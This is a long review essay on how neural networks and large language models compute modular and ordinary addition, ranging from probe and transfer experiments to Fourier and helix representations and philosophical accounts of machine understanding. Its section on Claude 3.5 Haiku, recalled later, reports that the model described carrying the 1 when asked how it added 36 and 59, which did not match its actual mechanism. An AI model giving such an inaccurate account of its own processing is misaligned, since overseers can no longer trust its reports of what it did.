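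A transformer could produce this pattern without learning a general fact about the operation. It uses the same embedding for a token in either position, and Power and colleagues pointed out that it can learn a symmetric operation by ignoring position. If it then averages the two embeddings, as in the Pizza algorithm, the strength of its signal depends on |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. That factor is the same for 30 + 40 and 40 + 30 but different for 25 + 45, so even in a half-trained network, mirrored pairs would agree more often than other pairs with the same sum. Some designs guarantee that mirrored pairs agree by adding the two embeddings at the start, as the MLP in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) does.

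Kvinge and colleagues' MLPs have separate weights for the two inputs, so agreement between mirrored pairs would be better evidence there. Kvinge and colleagues report that the MLPs also seem to learn some notion of commutativity, but that it is not robust. Mirrored pairs do seem to help networks learn. In *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024), a network learned addition modulo 53 from data that included each pair in only one order. Test accuracy peaked at 85% when the network trained on half of these pairs, but it generalised when it trained on 80% of them. The smaller amount of data was part of the problem, since raising the modulus to 75 to make up the number of pairs improved accuracy substantially.

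A harder test removes one element from the training data entirely and checks whether the network still gives the same answer when that element and another are swapped. Agreement fell after the early epochs and never recovered. It stayed above 1%, the rate for two independent, uniform guesses among 100 residues, but that baseline is too low because a network may favor some residues when it sees an unfamiliar token. If it spread its answers evenly over just ten residues, two independent guesses would agree 10% of the time.

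Kvinge and colleagues consider each test weak evidence on its own but find the combination suggestive. But in transformers, the shared embedding could explain all of these results, so combining them strengthens the case less than it seems to.

### Adding zero

To test whether networks learn the identity rule, Kvinge and colleagues compared accuracy on test pairs that contain the identity with accuracy on the whole test set. If a network had learned that adding zero leaves a number unchanged, its accuracy on those pairs should pull ahead at some point in training. The two accuracies rose together in every experiment.

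One would expect this from a network that adds angles. Zero sits at angle 0 on every circle, so the network gets a + 0 right by the same method it uses for a + 1, and it would gain nothing from a special rule for zero. Such a rule would also apply to few cases. Modulo 100, only 199 of the 10,000 pairs contain zero, and about 40 of those would be in a random 20% test set.

Kvinge and colleagues then held several elements out of training altogether and asked the networks to combine each with the identity. A person could answer by repeating the new element's name, without knowing anything about it. None of the networks could do this reliably.

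### A test that a network cannot pass

The failure is little evidence of what the networks had learned about zero. A network can learn a token's place in the group only from training equations that contain it, and a held-out token appears in none. Adding zero to that token only means repeating it, which doesn't depend on its place in the group. But the network still needs a link between the token as an input and the same token as an answer, and the set-up may not provide one.

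Suppose that 17 and 18 never occur in training, and that the network is an MLP. Its input and output weights for 17 are separate, and only the researchers' numbering connects them. If the initial output weights for 17 and 18 were swapped, training would run exactly as before, except that the two answers' logits would be swapped. Because the initial weights are random, both versions are equally likely, so over many runs the network answers "18" to 17 + 0 as often as "17". With ten held-out elements, its average accuracy on such questions can't exceed 10%, however well it has learned the rest of the table. In practice it will do worse, because a held-out element is never the right answer in training and every step pushes its logit down.

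*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar symmetry to prove that MLPs fail on unseen symbols in a wide range of tasks, however much data they train on. Transformers do better if the answer is a fixed label. With enough varied examples, they can learn to tell whether two symbols are the same, even when both are new. But if the answer is itself a new symbol, large transformers fail even at repeating their input. The proof of this failure covers only the start of training, when the loss on the new symbol does not improve. Adding one trainable number to each attention head removes the obstacle by letting the head pass its input straight through.

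Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found another obstacle in transformers that use the same vectors for input and output. They trained ten-layer models on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?" and held out 100 tokens. During training, the vectors of the unused tokens became nearly identical, so the models could hardly tell the new symbols apart. The models also learned never to output them. When the researchers froze all the token vectors at their random starting values, the models could solve problems with unseen symbols, given enough variety in training. The symbols in these problems are interchangeable, unlike the residues in an addition table, so freezing might not help with the test for zero. But the result shows that a model can fail on new tokens because of how its vectors were trained, even when it can learn the rule.

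The problem also disappears if the input spells out new elements. *Learning the symmetric group* (2025) wrote rearrangements as sequences of swaps, and networks trained on rearrangements of a few objects reached nearly 100% accuracy on rearrangements of many more objects.

### Testing a rule without testing addition

Any network that adds correctly would pass an easier test that held out only the pairs containing zero and kept every element in training, even without a rule for zero. Chang, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, avoided both problems by inventing an operation that no method of addition can compute.

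They trained a GPT-2 model, starting from random weights, on sums of six terms modulo 7, 11 and 13. For each test sum, the training data included either the same terms in another order or the same sum without its zero. The invented operation used the same elements but gave each collection of terms a random result, which reordering the terms or inserting a zero did not change. The model could answer a new version only by treating it as equivalent to one it had seen. They also included three operations for which order matters and inserting a zero can change the result, so that the model could not learn to ignore order and zeros everywhere.

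The model scored above 99% on all the tests, and it did no better on ordinary addition than on the invented operation. About 1,000 training examples per operation were enough for it to learn the rule about zero. The rule about order took between 10,000 and 20,000, which is still less than 1% of the nearly three million possible sums of six nonzero terms modulo 13. With 3,000 examples modulo 7, the model had memorised its training data but did poorly on reordered sums.

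This is good evidence that a transformer can learn both rules and attach them to particular operations. But Chang and colleagues built the data to make the rules useful, and the tests used only tokens the model had seen in training. Todd and colleagues trained models on sequences in which the letters change meaning from one sequence to the next, and these models also learned to recognise an identity. In a single fixed table, a network that adds angles gains little from either rule.

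### Which subgroups can a probe read?

A subgroup is another general feature of a table. For example, the even residues modulo 100 form a subgroup under addition, since the sum of two even numbers is even. Kvinge and colleagues found that networks did not learn the entries within a subgroup earlier than the rest. They then trained linear probes to tell from a network's internal activity whether both inputs belonged to a given subgroup.

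For a subgroup that contains half the elements, both inputs belong to it in only a quarter of all pairs, so a probe that always output "no" would be right 75% of the time. Kvinge and colleagues therefore trained other probes to detect whether both inputs belonged to a random set of the same size. They tested five subgroups: those with 50 and 20 elements modulo 100, the rotations of the 30-sided and 50-sided polygons, and the 60 even permutations in S5. The probes generally did much better on subgroups than on random sets, especially in later layers.

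The results varied widely between runs. Some networks predicted the operation accurately even though the probe did little better than guessing. The probe found no trace of the even permutations in transformers that learned S5 within 20 to 50 epochs, but it could find them in those that took more than 100. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that slower, grokking-like training leads to cleaner solutions.

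For modular addition, the choice of frequencies could also explain the variation. At frequency 50, the wave cos(2π · 50a/100) is 1 for even residues and −1 for odd ones. The sum of the waves for the two inputs is 2 if both are even, 0 if only one is, and −2 if neither is, so a linear probe can detect that both are even with a threshold between 0 and 2. A network that uses this frequency therefore makes the even residues easy to read, but one that uses only other frequencies may not.

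The same wave would let a probe detect pairs of odd residues just as easily, with a threshold between −2 and 0. The odd residues are not a subgroup, because the sum of two odd numbers is even. Comparison with a random set is therefore a limited control. It shows that the network's activity reflects a pattern in the table, but not that the network marks subgroups as special.

### Reusing what one operation taught

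If a network has learned something general about modular arithmetic, parts of it should help with other operations. The freezing experiments of Furuta and colleagues covered more than addition and multiplication. For each operation modulo 97, they looked for the smallest share of the table from which a network could learn the rest, with and without parts taken from an addition network:

| Operation | From scratch | Addition's embedding | Addition's middle layers |
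|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 2a − 3b | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| a² + ab + b² | 80% | 90% | failed at every share |
| a³ + ab | 90% | failed at every share | failed at every share |

Both parts helped with expressions close to addition and hindered the network on more complicated ones. But a failed transfer doesn't necessarily mean that the transferred part contained the wrong method. The middle layers of a subtraction network did not help a new network learn subtraction, even though they had worked for subtraction in the original network. They may work only with embeddings arranged in a particular way, an arrangement the new network did not learn.

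Furuta and colleagues also trained single networks on several operations at once. A network trained on addition, subtraction and multiplication together needed more than 30% of each table, although 30% was enough for each operation separately. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), a network with shared layers learned addition, multiplication and a² + b² modulo 97 after 17,900, 24,800 and 30,500 steps, respectively. Networks trained on only one of these operations took fewer than 5,000 steps.

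One mixture did help networks, which learned a² + ab + b² more easily when they also trained on a² + b² and (a + b)². The first expression is half the sum of the other two, but it is unknown whether the networks use this relation.

### From one table to a family of tables

In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer can generalise to whole tables that were absent from training. Each table has the form z = ax + by modulo 29, where a and b are fixed, so there are 29² = 841 tables. Each input sequence gives up to 32 examples from one table without revealing a or b, and the transformer has to predict each z. The tokens always stand for the same residues, unlike the letters in Todd and colleagues' work.

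With few tables in training, the network could only match a sequence to one it had already learned. Once training included at least 256 tables, about 30% of the total, a six-layer network could also solve tables it had never seen. Its performance on the training tables declined at the same time, which He, Doshi and colleagues take as a sign that it had changed its method. With exactly 256 tables, the ability to solve unseen tables faded as training continued, so the researchers had to stop early to keep it. Networks needed at least two layers to solve unseen tables.

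The researchers identified two methods. Suppose the hidden table is z = 2x + 3y, and the sequence includes the examples (1, 2) → 8 and (4, 1) → 11.

- In ratio matching, the network looks for an example that is a multiple of the query. The query (3, 6) is three times (1, 2), so the answer is 3 × 8 = 24.
- In modular regression, it combines several examples. The query (5, 3) is not a multiple of either, but it is their sum, so the answer is 8 + 11 = 19.

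Two-layer networks relied on ratio matching, and their correct answers were mainly to queries that this method can solve. Four-layer networks also started with ratio matching but moved to modular regression as the examples accumulated, and they reached nearly perfect accuracy on unseen tables. In the two-layer network, one attention head arranged pairs of numbers on a circle of circles, ordered by their discrete logarithms, which suits multiplication.

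Both methods depend on the fact that, in every table in the family, multiplying or adding inputs does the same to their results. No single entry contains this fact, and the networks used it on tables that were not in their training data. That is much closer to general knowledge of an operation than anything in the tests by Kvinge and colleagues, but it is limited to the family. Both methods would give wrong answers for x² + y², and nothing in training required the networks to detect such a case.

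### Who knows that the even residues form a subgroup?

A network trained on a single table also differs from a list of entries in that its entries depend on one another. For example, moving the embedding of 50 to a different angle would affect all 225 entries in the table modulo 113 that have 50 as an input.

This dependence makes the network follow general rules without storing them as rules. A network that adds angles gives the same answer for a + b and b + a because the angles have the same sum in either order. A researcher can infer from the weights that this holds for every pair. The network can only output a residue for one pair at a time, and nobody has found a part of it that represents the rule.

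The researcher contributes even more with subgroups. Kvinge and colleagues chose the sets in advance and labelled the pairs for the probes. They acknowledge that knowing what to look for is the main difficulty in using networks for discovery. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 elements out of 100, too many to probe one by one. The waves in the weights could narrow the search to a few candidates, but someone would still have to check which are closed under addition.

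## Do large language models do arithmetic in the same way?

Researchers study small networks that add modulo 113 partly in the hope that their findings will carry over to large language models, which learn from ordinary text and are far harder to analyse. If a language model also adds by combining points on circles, the small networks are evidence about how it works. If it doesn't, we may learn little from them beyond how small networks work.

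Neel Nanda, the first author of the modulus 113 study, has warned against expecting too much from it. The analysis first appeared in a blog post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), and Nanda later reviewed it in a comment on the post. Nanda was proud of the work, mainly because it proved that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, but thought people overrate it. The techniques were specific to modular addition and "not very useful on real models", though Nanda hoped they would be relevant to how language models add. Nanda also thought people underestimate how much harder even a one-layer language model is to interpret. Grokking can be a misleading guide to how language models learn, because it requires finely balanced settings and many passes over the same data.

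### Numbers on circles

A language model is first pretrained, meaning it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reported that pretrained models represent numbers by waves, as the small networks do. Their attention layers mostly use short waves, for example to work out whether a sum is even, and their MLP layers mostly use long waves to approximate the size of the sum. A model trained from scratch on addition used only the long waves and was less accurate. Giving an untrained model the token embeddings of a pretrained one fixed this, so models seem to learn the short waves from pretraining on text.

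In language models, the strongest waves repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits decimal notation. A wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and one with period 10 follows the last digit. In the small networks, the periods of the strongest waves vary from run to run.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested whether models use these waves. They studied three models with six to eight billion weights, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. To describe a model's activity for a number a, they used a itself together with

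cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A point that moves steadily along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, so they call this a generalised helix. They then ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its activity for that number with the helix for the right one. The table shows how far this raised the logit of the right answer, compared with inserting the real activity or two other approximations of it:

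| What they inserted | a + b | a − 23 | a × 1.5 | a ÷ 5, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 | 5.48 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 | 4.55 |
| Principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 | 5.24 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 | 4.55 |

The helix recovers most of the effect for addition and subtraction. But it does worse than the principal components for multiplication and division, so the activity for a number must contain something that the helix leaves out.

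Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add with the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it. Their main evidence is that the helix for a + b describes the activity at the last token well, in some layers better than 27 principal components do. But the Pizza algorithm also ends with the position of a + b on each circle, so the result is good evidence that the models use circles but weaker evidence that they use the Clock algorithm.

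Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, also combines the size of a sum with its last digit. In 2025, researchers at the company traced how it adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another contains a feature (a recurring pattern of internal activity) that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. The same feature is active in text with no plus sign, such as when the model predicts the publication year of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. When the researchers swapped it for the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match what the researchers found.

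Adding last digits is addition modulo 10, and Claude seems to do it with a lookup table, whereas a small network would use circles. The method of analysis may partly explain the difference, because it breaks activity down into separate features and so might split a circle into pieces.

### Six months after August

Questions about the calendar involve modular addition too. Six months after August is February, because August is month 8 and 8 + 6 = 14, which is 2 modulo 12. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B computes 14 as an ordinary sum and then converts 14 to February. The model does not move six steps round a circle, although it represents the months on one. It uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition.

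The circles the model uses for the sum have periods such as 2, 5 and 10. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where much of the research took place, gives the example of 17, which is at position 1 on the circle with period 2, position 2 on the circle with period 5, position 7 on the circle with period 10, and position 17 on the circle with period 100. To add 6 and 8, the model adds separately on each circle.

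Feucht and colleagues first located the calculation. They searched for the few directions in the model's activity that carry the month, the number of months to add, or the answer, and tested them by patching. Just before the MLP in layer 18, patching the month changed the answer as predicted in over 95% of cases. Just after it, this success rate fell by about 80 points, and the researchers could patch the answer instead. They could not reliably find the circle of months at this position until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined its inputs. Further interventions tested what layer 18 computes:

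| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Insert the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months | The model answers "February", about as reliably as it answers such questions normally |
| Insert the sum from "six months after August" into an addition problem | The model answers 14, or sometimes 114; this works in over 60% of cases |
| Set the circles to a different sum | The answer moves to the matching month, day or hour |
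| Switch off 28 neurons in layer 18 | Accuracy on addition falls from 95% to 24% |
| Switch off all the other neurons in that layer's MLP | Accuracy on addition falls from 95% to 86% |

The second intervention is the most informative. Months 3 and 15 are both March, so a model that only moved round the circle of months would not distinguish the two sums. After the patch, Llama gave different numbers for such sums. The patch also produced the right sum for 63% of the questions that Llama had answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, so many of its mistakes come from converting the sum to a month.

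The strange answer 114 is consistent with the proposed circles. Their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same position on every circle.

The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and within each group their outputs add up to an arrow that points towards the right position on the circle. Two of the neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. Without them, some probability moves from the right answer to the answers next to it. The circles thus correct each other's near misses, as in the modulus 113 network. However, Llama can multiply more easily than the small networks because each of its neurons multiplies two weighted sums. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that depends on the month, day or hour and another that depends on the number to add.

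This is the closest match so far between a small network and a language model, but it has gaps. Feucht and colleagues had to set the circles to ten times their natural size to change the answer, which suggests that other activity also matters. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". Nobody has worked out how the model gets from 14 to February, and the study covers only one model and does not include subtraction. Llama also did poorly when asked explicitly for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24, although the small networks excel at modular addition.

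### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied some of the same models and reached a different conclusion. They tested addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep most of the performance, and many of them responded to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one active neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an input within a certain range. Each raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, a little, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both memorisation and a single algorithm.

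The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of heuristic. Their rule was generous, since a neuron counted as matching a heuristic if its strongest responses overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts that fit that heuristic. They also derived the types by looking at the neurons' activity, so the types are better at describing that activity than at explaining it.

A neuron can fit both accounts. One that responds when the sum is even can be described as a heuristic or as a wave with period 2. One that responds to results from 150 to 180 indicates rough size, as the straight part of the helix does. Neurons in a small modular network also look like separate rules when researchers examine them one at a time. Nikankin and colleagues accept the evidence for waves but regard them as part of a more complex mechanism.

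Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons are coordinated. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron raises the scores of answers that fit its own pattern, and accuracy depends on how many useful patterns happen to apply to a problem. In Feucht and colleagues' account, the neurons for one period point in different directions and give the right position only in combination. Their evidence is good for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but it doesn't cover the other layers where Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics, or the three operations besides addition. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important for that operation alone, so a finding about addition may not apply to division.

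### Shortcuts in multiplication

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, argue that language models learn mappings from a few input symbols to one output symbol instead of learning to compute. On their view, models start with the simplest mappings and add more complicated ones when they must. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on multiplying numbers with three to five digits, with each digit as a separate token.

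Their unit of analysis is the subgroup, which has nothing to do with subgroups in group theory. It consists of some of the input digits and one output digit. To measure its quality, they replace all the other input digits with zeros, multiply, and check whether the chosen output digit is still right. The quality is the share of problems for which it is. Take 47 × 56 = 2,632:

| Output digit | Digits kept | New product | Prediction | Right digit |
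|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 and 6 | 7 × 6 = 42 | 2 | 2 |
| Tens | 7 and 6 | 7 × 6 = 42 | 4 | 3 |
| Tens | 7 and 5 | 7 × 50 = 350 | 5 | 3 |
| Tens | 4 and 6 | 40 × 6 = 240 | 4 | 3 |
| Thousands | 4 and 5 | 40 × 50 = 2,000 | 2 | 2 |

The units digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so that subgroup has a quality of 1. The leading digits often give the right first digit, but not always. For example, 93 × 47 is 4,371, while 90 × 40 is 3,600. No pair of input digits reliably predicts the middle digits.

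The models' accuracy followed the same pattern. It exceeded 95% for the first and last digits of the answer but fell to about 10%, no better than guessing, for the middle digits when the numbers were longer. Deng and colleagues regard this U-shape as strong evidence that the models learn shortcuts.

But many imperfect methods would produce a U-shape. The middle digits depend on the most input digits and carries, so someone who knew long multiplication but made occasional mistakes would also get them wrong most often. The best shortcut in the table, finding the units digit from 7 × 6, is also the first step of long multiplication.

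Deng and colleagues also changed the rules of the tasks. Models trained on a + b + 15 scored within one percentage point of models trained on a + b. One would expect this if the models only match symbols to symbols. But a network that adds angles would also learn the new task easily, since adding 15 only rotates the circle of answers by a fixed amount. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, and Deng and colleagues did not look for circles or heuristics inside the models.

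They also treat mapping symbols to symbols as the opposite of computing. The modulus 113 network does both, because it uses a general method to add numbers that it receives only as arbitrary symbols.

These results need not conflict with the evidence for circles in addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied unmodified pretrained models adding single-token numbers, while Deng and colleagues retrained models to multiply digit by digit. A model could use circles to add and still lack a general method for long multiplication. Performance also depends on whether the model can write out intermediate steps. When Deng and colleagues compared methods, accuracy on multiplication rose from 73% for direct answers to 98% when the models learned to work through eight steps of Egyptian multiplication, which relies on repeated doubling.

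### The same waves without the same function

Finding waves in a language model doesn't show that the model can use them. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including older word embeddings that don't come from a language model. They found the same peaks in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, perhaps because people write round numbers more often.

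They then trained models with about 300 million weights on the same ten billion tokens of text, and used linear probes to read a number's last digit from its embedding. The scores run from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect accuracy:

| Source of the number representations | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | yes | 78 |
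| LSTM, an older recurrent network | yes | about 0 |
| How often each number occurs in the text | yes | about 0 |
| Transformer trained on text with its numbers replaced at random | yes | about 0 |

The random replacements in the last row kept each number as common as before, so frequency alone is enough to produce the peaks. The last digit became readable only when the transformer also saw numbers in their usual contexts.

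A simplified version of an example by Fu and colleagues shows how a spectrum can mislead. Each number from 0 to 99 is placed on a line at the sum of its two digits, so 39, 48 and 93 are all at 12, and the position doesn't reveal the last digit. If the contribution of the tens digit is divided by a thousand, 39 moves to 9.003, 48 to 8.004 and 93 to 3.009, and the last digit is easy to read. Yet the peaks for period 10 are exactly as high as before, because they depend only on the average position of the numbers with each last digit, and the division doesn't change the distances between those averages. Fu and colleagues prove that a representation can have peaks of any height while a linear probe still does barely better than guessing.

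Fu and colleagues name Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred modular structure from a spectrum. That criticism is too broad, because Nanda and colleagues also tested the waves by removing them. It applies more strongly to studies that compare networks by their spectra alone. A model may not use the information a probe can read from it, but there is some evidence that this information matters here. When Fu and colleagues trained the transformers further on long addition, the one pretrained on ordinary text learned markedly faster than the one pretrained on text with random numbers.

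How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects whether circles appear. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition, with one token for every number from 0 to 999 and several tokens for longer numbers. When the numbers had up to nine digits, each group of three digits in the answer was a sum modulo 1,000. For example, 700 + 800 gives 500 in one group and a carry of 1 to the next. In every run on this task, the models developed peaks at the expected periods, and probes could read the numbers' remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When both inputs and the answer were below 1,000, no sum wrapped around. The models then developed different waves depending on the training method and the random starting weights, and the probes stayed near chance.

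This supports the view that small networks use circles largely because modular sums wrap around, but wrapping is not the whole explanation. Probes could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 from models that learned addition in base 15, but failed on models trained in base 16, which had peaks at arbitrary frequencies. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 each split into two smaller moduli with no common factor, while 16 does not. But 113 doesn't split either, and networks trained with that modulus still form circles.

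### Does language help a model learn zero?

None of these experiments isolates what a model gains from language when it learns arithmetic. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested this directly, by measuring whether a model trained on sums without zero could solve sums with zero, and whether earlier training on text helped.

They used a transformer the size of GPT-2, with 124 million weights. They pretrained one copy on English text and left another without pretraining. To keep arithmetic out of the text, they wrote most numbers as words and then removed passages that still contained digits or mathematical symbols. Common dates and times stayed in, so the pretrained copy did see some digits, and it could also learn the ordinary uses of number words.

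Both copies then learned from 10,000 problems such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. No training problem had a zero to the left of the equals sign or an answer of exactly 0, but the digit 0 was not completely new, because it appeared at the end of answers such as 10. The test problems all involved zero, for example 3 − 3 = 0 and 2 + 6 + 0 = 8.

Neither copy learned to solve them, even after 50,000 training steps. A much smaller transformer also failed, as did a copy pretrained on text that included numbers. Zeng and colleagues created new digit tokens for two open models with a billion weights, and these failed too.

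The task is hard because the model had never seen the symbol as an input to a sum, which was also true of the held-out elements in Kvinge and colleagues' experiments. But here the training answers gave the model more information. Since 5 + 5 ends in 0 and 5 + 6 ends in 1, they imply that 0 comes just before 1. To use this, the model would have to apply what it had learned about the last digit of an answer to a number being added.

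Zero may not be special in this respect. When Zeng and colleagues held out each of the other digits in turn, the pretrained model did best on those in the middle of the range and had the most trouble with 0 and 9. In base 8, the hardest digits were 0 and 7. They suggest that the model can handle a missing digit between familiar ones but struggles with one outside their range. If so, the failure with zero has more to do with its position at the end of the range than with the idea of nothing.

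Pretraining on language began to help once the training data included a few problems with zero. With 64 of them, the pretrained model got over 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. Compared with a copy that had no pretraining, it needed an average of 48.5% fewer examples to reach the same accuracy (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 55.9%, over five runs).

Language pretraining thus made the model learn faster from examples of zero, but the model still needed those examples. It is less clear whether language itself was responsible. In the first experiment, the pretrained copies also had lower training loss on the problems without zero, so pretraining may just have given them better starting weights for arithmetic in general. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the model drew on words such as "nothing". Pretraining a third copy on the same text with its words in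 random order could show whether the benefit depends on sentences or only on earlier training.

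## When can a network be said to know or understand?

A network that has learned addition modulo 113 gets every sum right without ever having been given anything to count. Claude adds 36 and 59 correctly and then describes a method it did not use. Whether either of them knows or understands addition depends on both what researchers find inside it and what knowing and understanding require. Several philosophers have used modular addition as an example when trying to state those requirements, because researchers can explain in unusual detail how such a network works.

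### Performance and what produces it

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and so ignores air resistance. LOOK-UP gets 83% of a test right and EQUATION gets 76%. A scientist who thinks understanding is good performance will say LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Another may prefer EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and distance, and treat the test score as indirect evidence of understanding at best.

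These scientists agree on all the facts but disagree about whether performance constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it. Chen, Grimm and colleagues call the first view ability-based and the second model-based. Either view can include a further requirement about conscious experience or about the system's history, for instance that it learned through contact with the thing it is supposed to understand.

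Someone with an ability-based view can still prefer EQUATION by testing both systems on times missing from LOOK-UP's table. Modular addition allows no such test, because a lookup table can hold the answers for all 12,769 pairs. Anyone who thinks the trained network understands something the complete table does not must therefore point to the network's insides or its history.

### Three accounts of the same network

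Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets four conditions for understanding some property of a target, such as the answer to each sum:

- Part of the system works as an adequate model of the target.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the model to the target.
- The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

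Freeborn keeps these conditions undemanding so that they can apply to machines. In modular addition, the links are the assignment of a token to each residue and the rule that the token with the highest logit is the answer. They count as part of the system only if they are fixed in advance and run automatically, which stops an observer from choosing an interpretation afterwards that makes the outputs correct. Still, the usual links are one of 112 equally good sets, because 112 relabellings leave the addition table unchanged.

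The condition about memorising is harder to apply. One of Freeborn's tests is to change something that should make no difference, such as the labels in a way that preserves the table, and check that the answers stay correct. A complete lookup table would pass. The other test is compression. If H is a hypothesis about some data D, and L is the length of a description, H captures a real pattern only if

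L(H) + L(D given H) < L(D),

so that stating the rule and its exceptions takes less space than listing the data. Addition modulo 113 easily passes, since its rule takes one line. But the network has over 200,000 weights, which even at one bit each would take up more space than the 87,000 bits of the table. What is short is the description of the algorithm that the weights carry out. Researchers can apply the test here only because they have worked out that algorithm.

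Freeborn also trained a two-layer transformer on 60% of the table. It generalised after a long delay, although Nanda and colleagues' one-layer networks had generalised immediately with that much data. For each possible answer, Freeborn arranged the logits for all pairs in a 113 × 113 grid and took its Fourier transform, which was concentrated in a small part of the spectrum. Concentration alone is weaker evidence of an algorithm than it seems, because a complete lookup table would produce it too. Whether an answer is right depends only on a + b, which confines the table's transform to 113 of its 12,769 components. But the table would use those 113 equally, so a preference for a few frequencies is better evidence.

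Freeborn concludes that the modular addition network understands its task but finds no sign that it understands arithmetic in general. The network is an exception to Freeborn's main thesis, the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, which holds that deep learning systems usually acquire real but patchy understanding, made up of local rules that do little to support one another. The network starts with such rules, but after it generalises, it uses one procedure for every answer. Freeborn attributes the change to weight decay and the simplicity of the task, and writes that without weight decay the network would go on memorising indefinitely. Other experiments contradict that last claim, since networks have generalised without any weight penalty once researchers dealt with rounding errors.

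Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand is to see connections, and distinguish three kinds of understanding:

| Kind | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures |
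| State-of-the-world | Things and their properties, as facts | A network that keeps track of the board in the game of Othello |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | The modular addition network |

In their view, the network meets the main conditions that philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. Its procedure relies on true trigonometric identities, brings thousands of separate facts under one principle, and gives correct answers in new cases. They add that this understanding is "crystallized", because the weights stop changing when training ends. The network could not work out the rule of an unfamiliar table from a few examples. Todd and colleagues' in-context network comes closer, though only for small tables like those it was trained on.

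A pocket calculator is a problem for this account and for Freeborn's. It also applies a short, correct procedure to new sums, and fixed links connect its keys and display to numbers. Anyone who denies that a calculator understands addition needs a further condition. That condition could be historical, since the network learned its procedure from examples while engineers designed the calculator's. Beckmann and Queloz lean this way when they write that the model "discovered" the principle. But if an engineer copied the trained weights into a new network, the copy would have the same circles and give the same answers without having discovered anything, and it would be odd to say that it understands less. The alternative is to accept that calculators understand addition in a minimal sense, which fits Freeborn's aim but makes the conclusion less surprising.

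It is also unclear whether the network understands the principle or only applies it. A researcher can see from the trigonometric identities why the procedure works for every pair. The network contains no statement of these identities, and the tests by Kvinge and colleagues gave little evidence that such networks learn even simple laws separately from the answers.

Sceptics have compared language models to giant lookup tables. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) reply that this comparison fits the early, memorising phase of Nanda and colleagues' network, but that the later phases show transformers can learn general, rule-like algorithms. They also use the case to show what interpretability adds to tests of behaviour, which reveal that accuracy has improved but not what has changed inside the network. The example refutes the claim that transformers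 can only memorise, but it doesn't show that any particular language model has learned a general rule for any particular task.

### Could it all be looked up?

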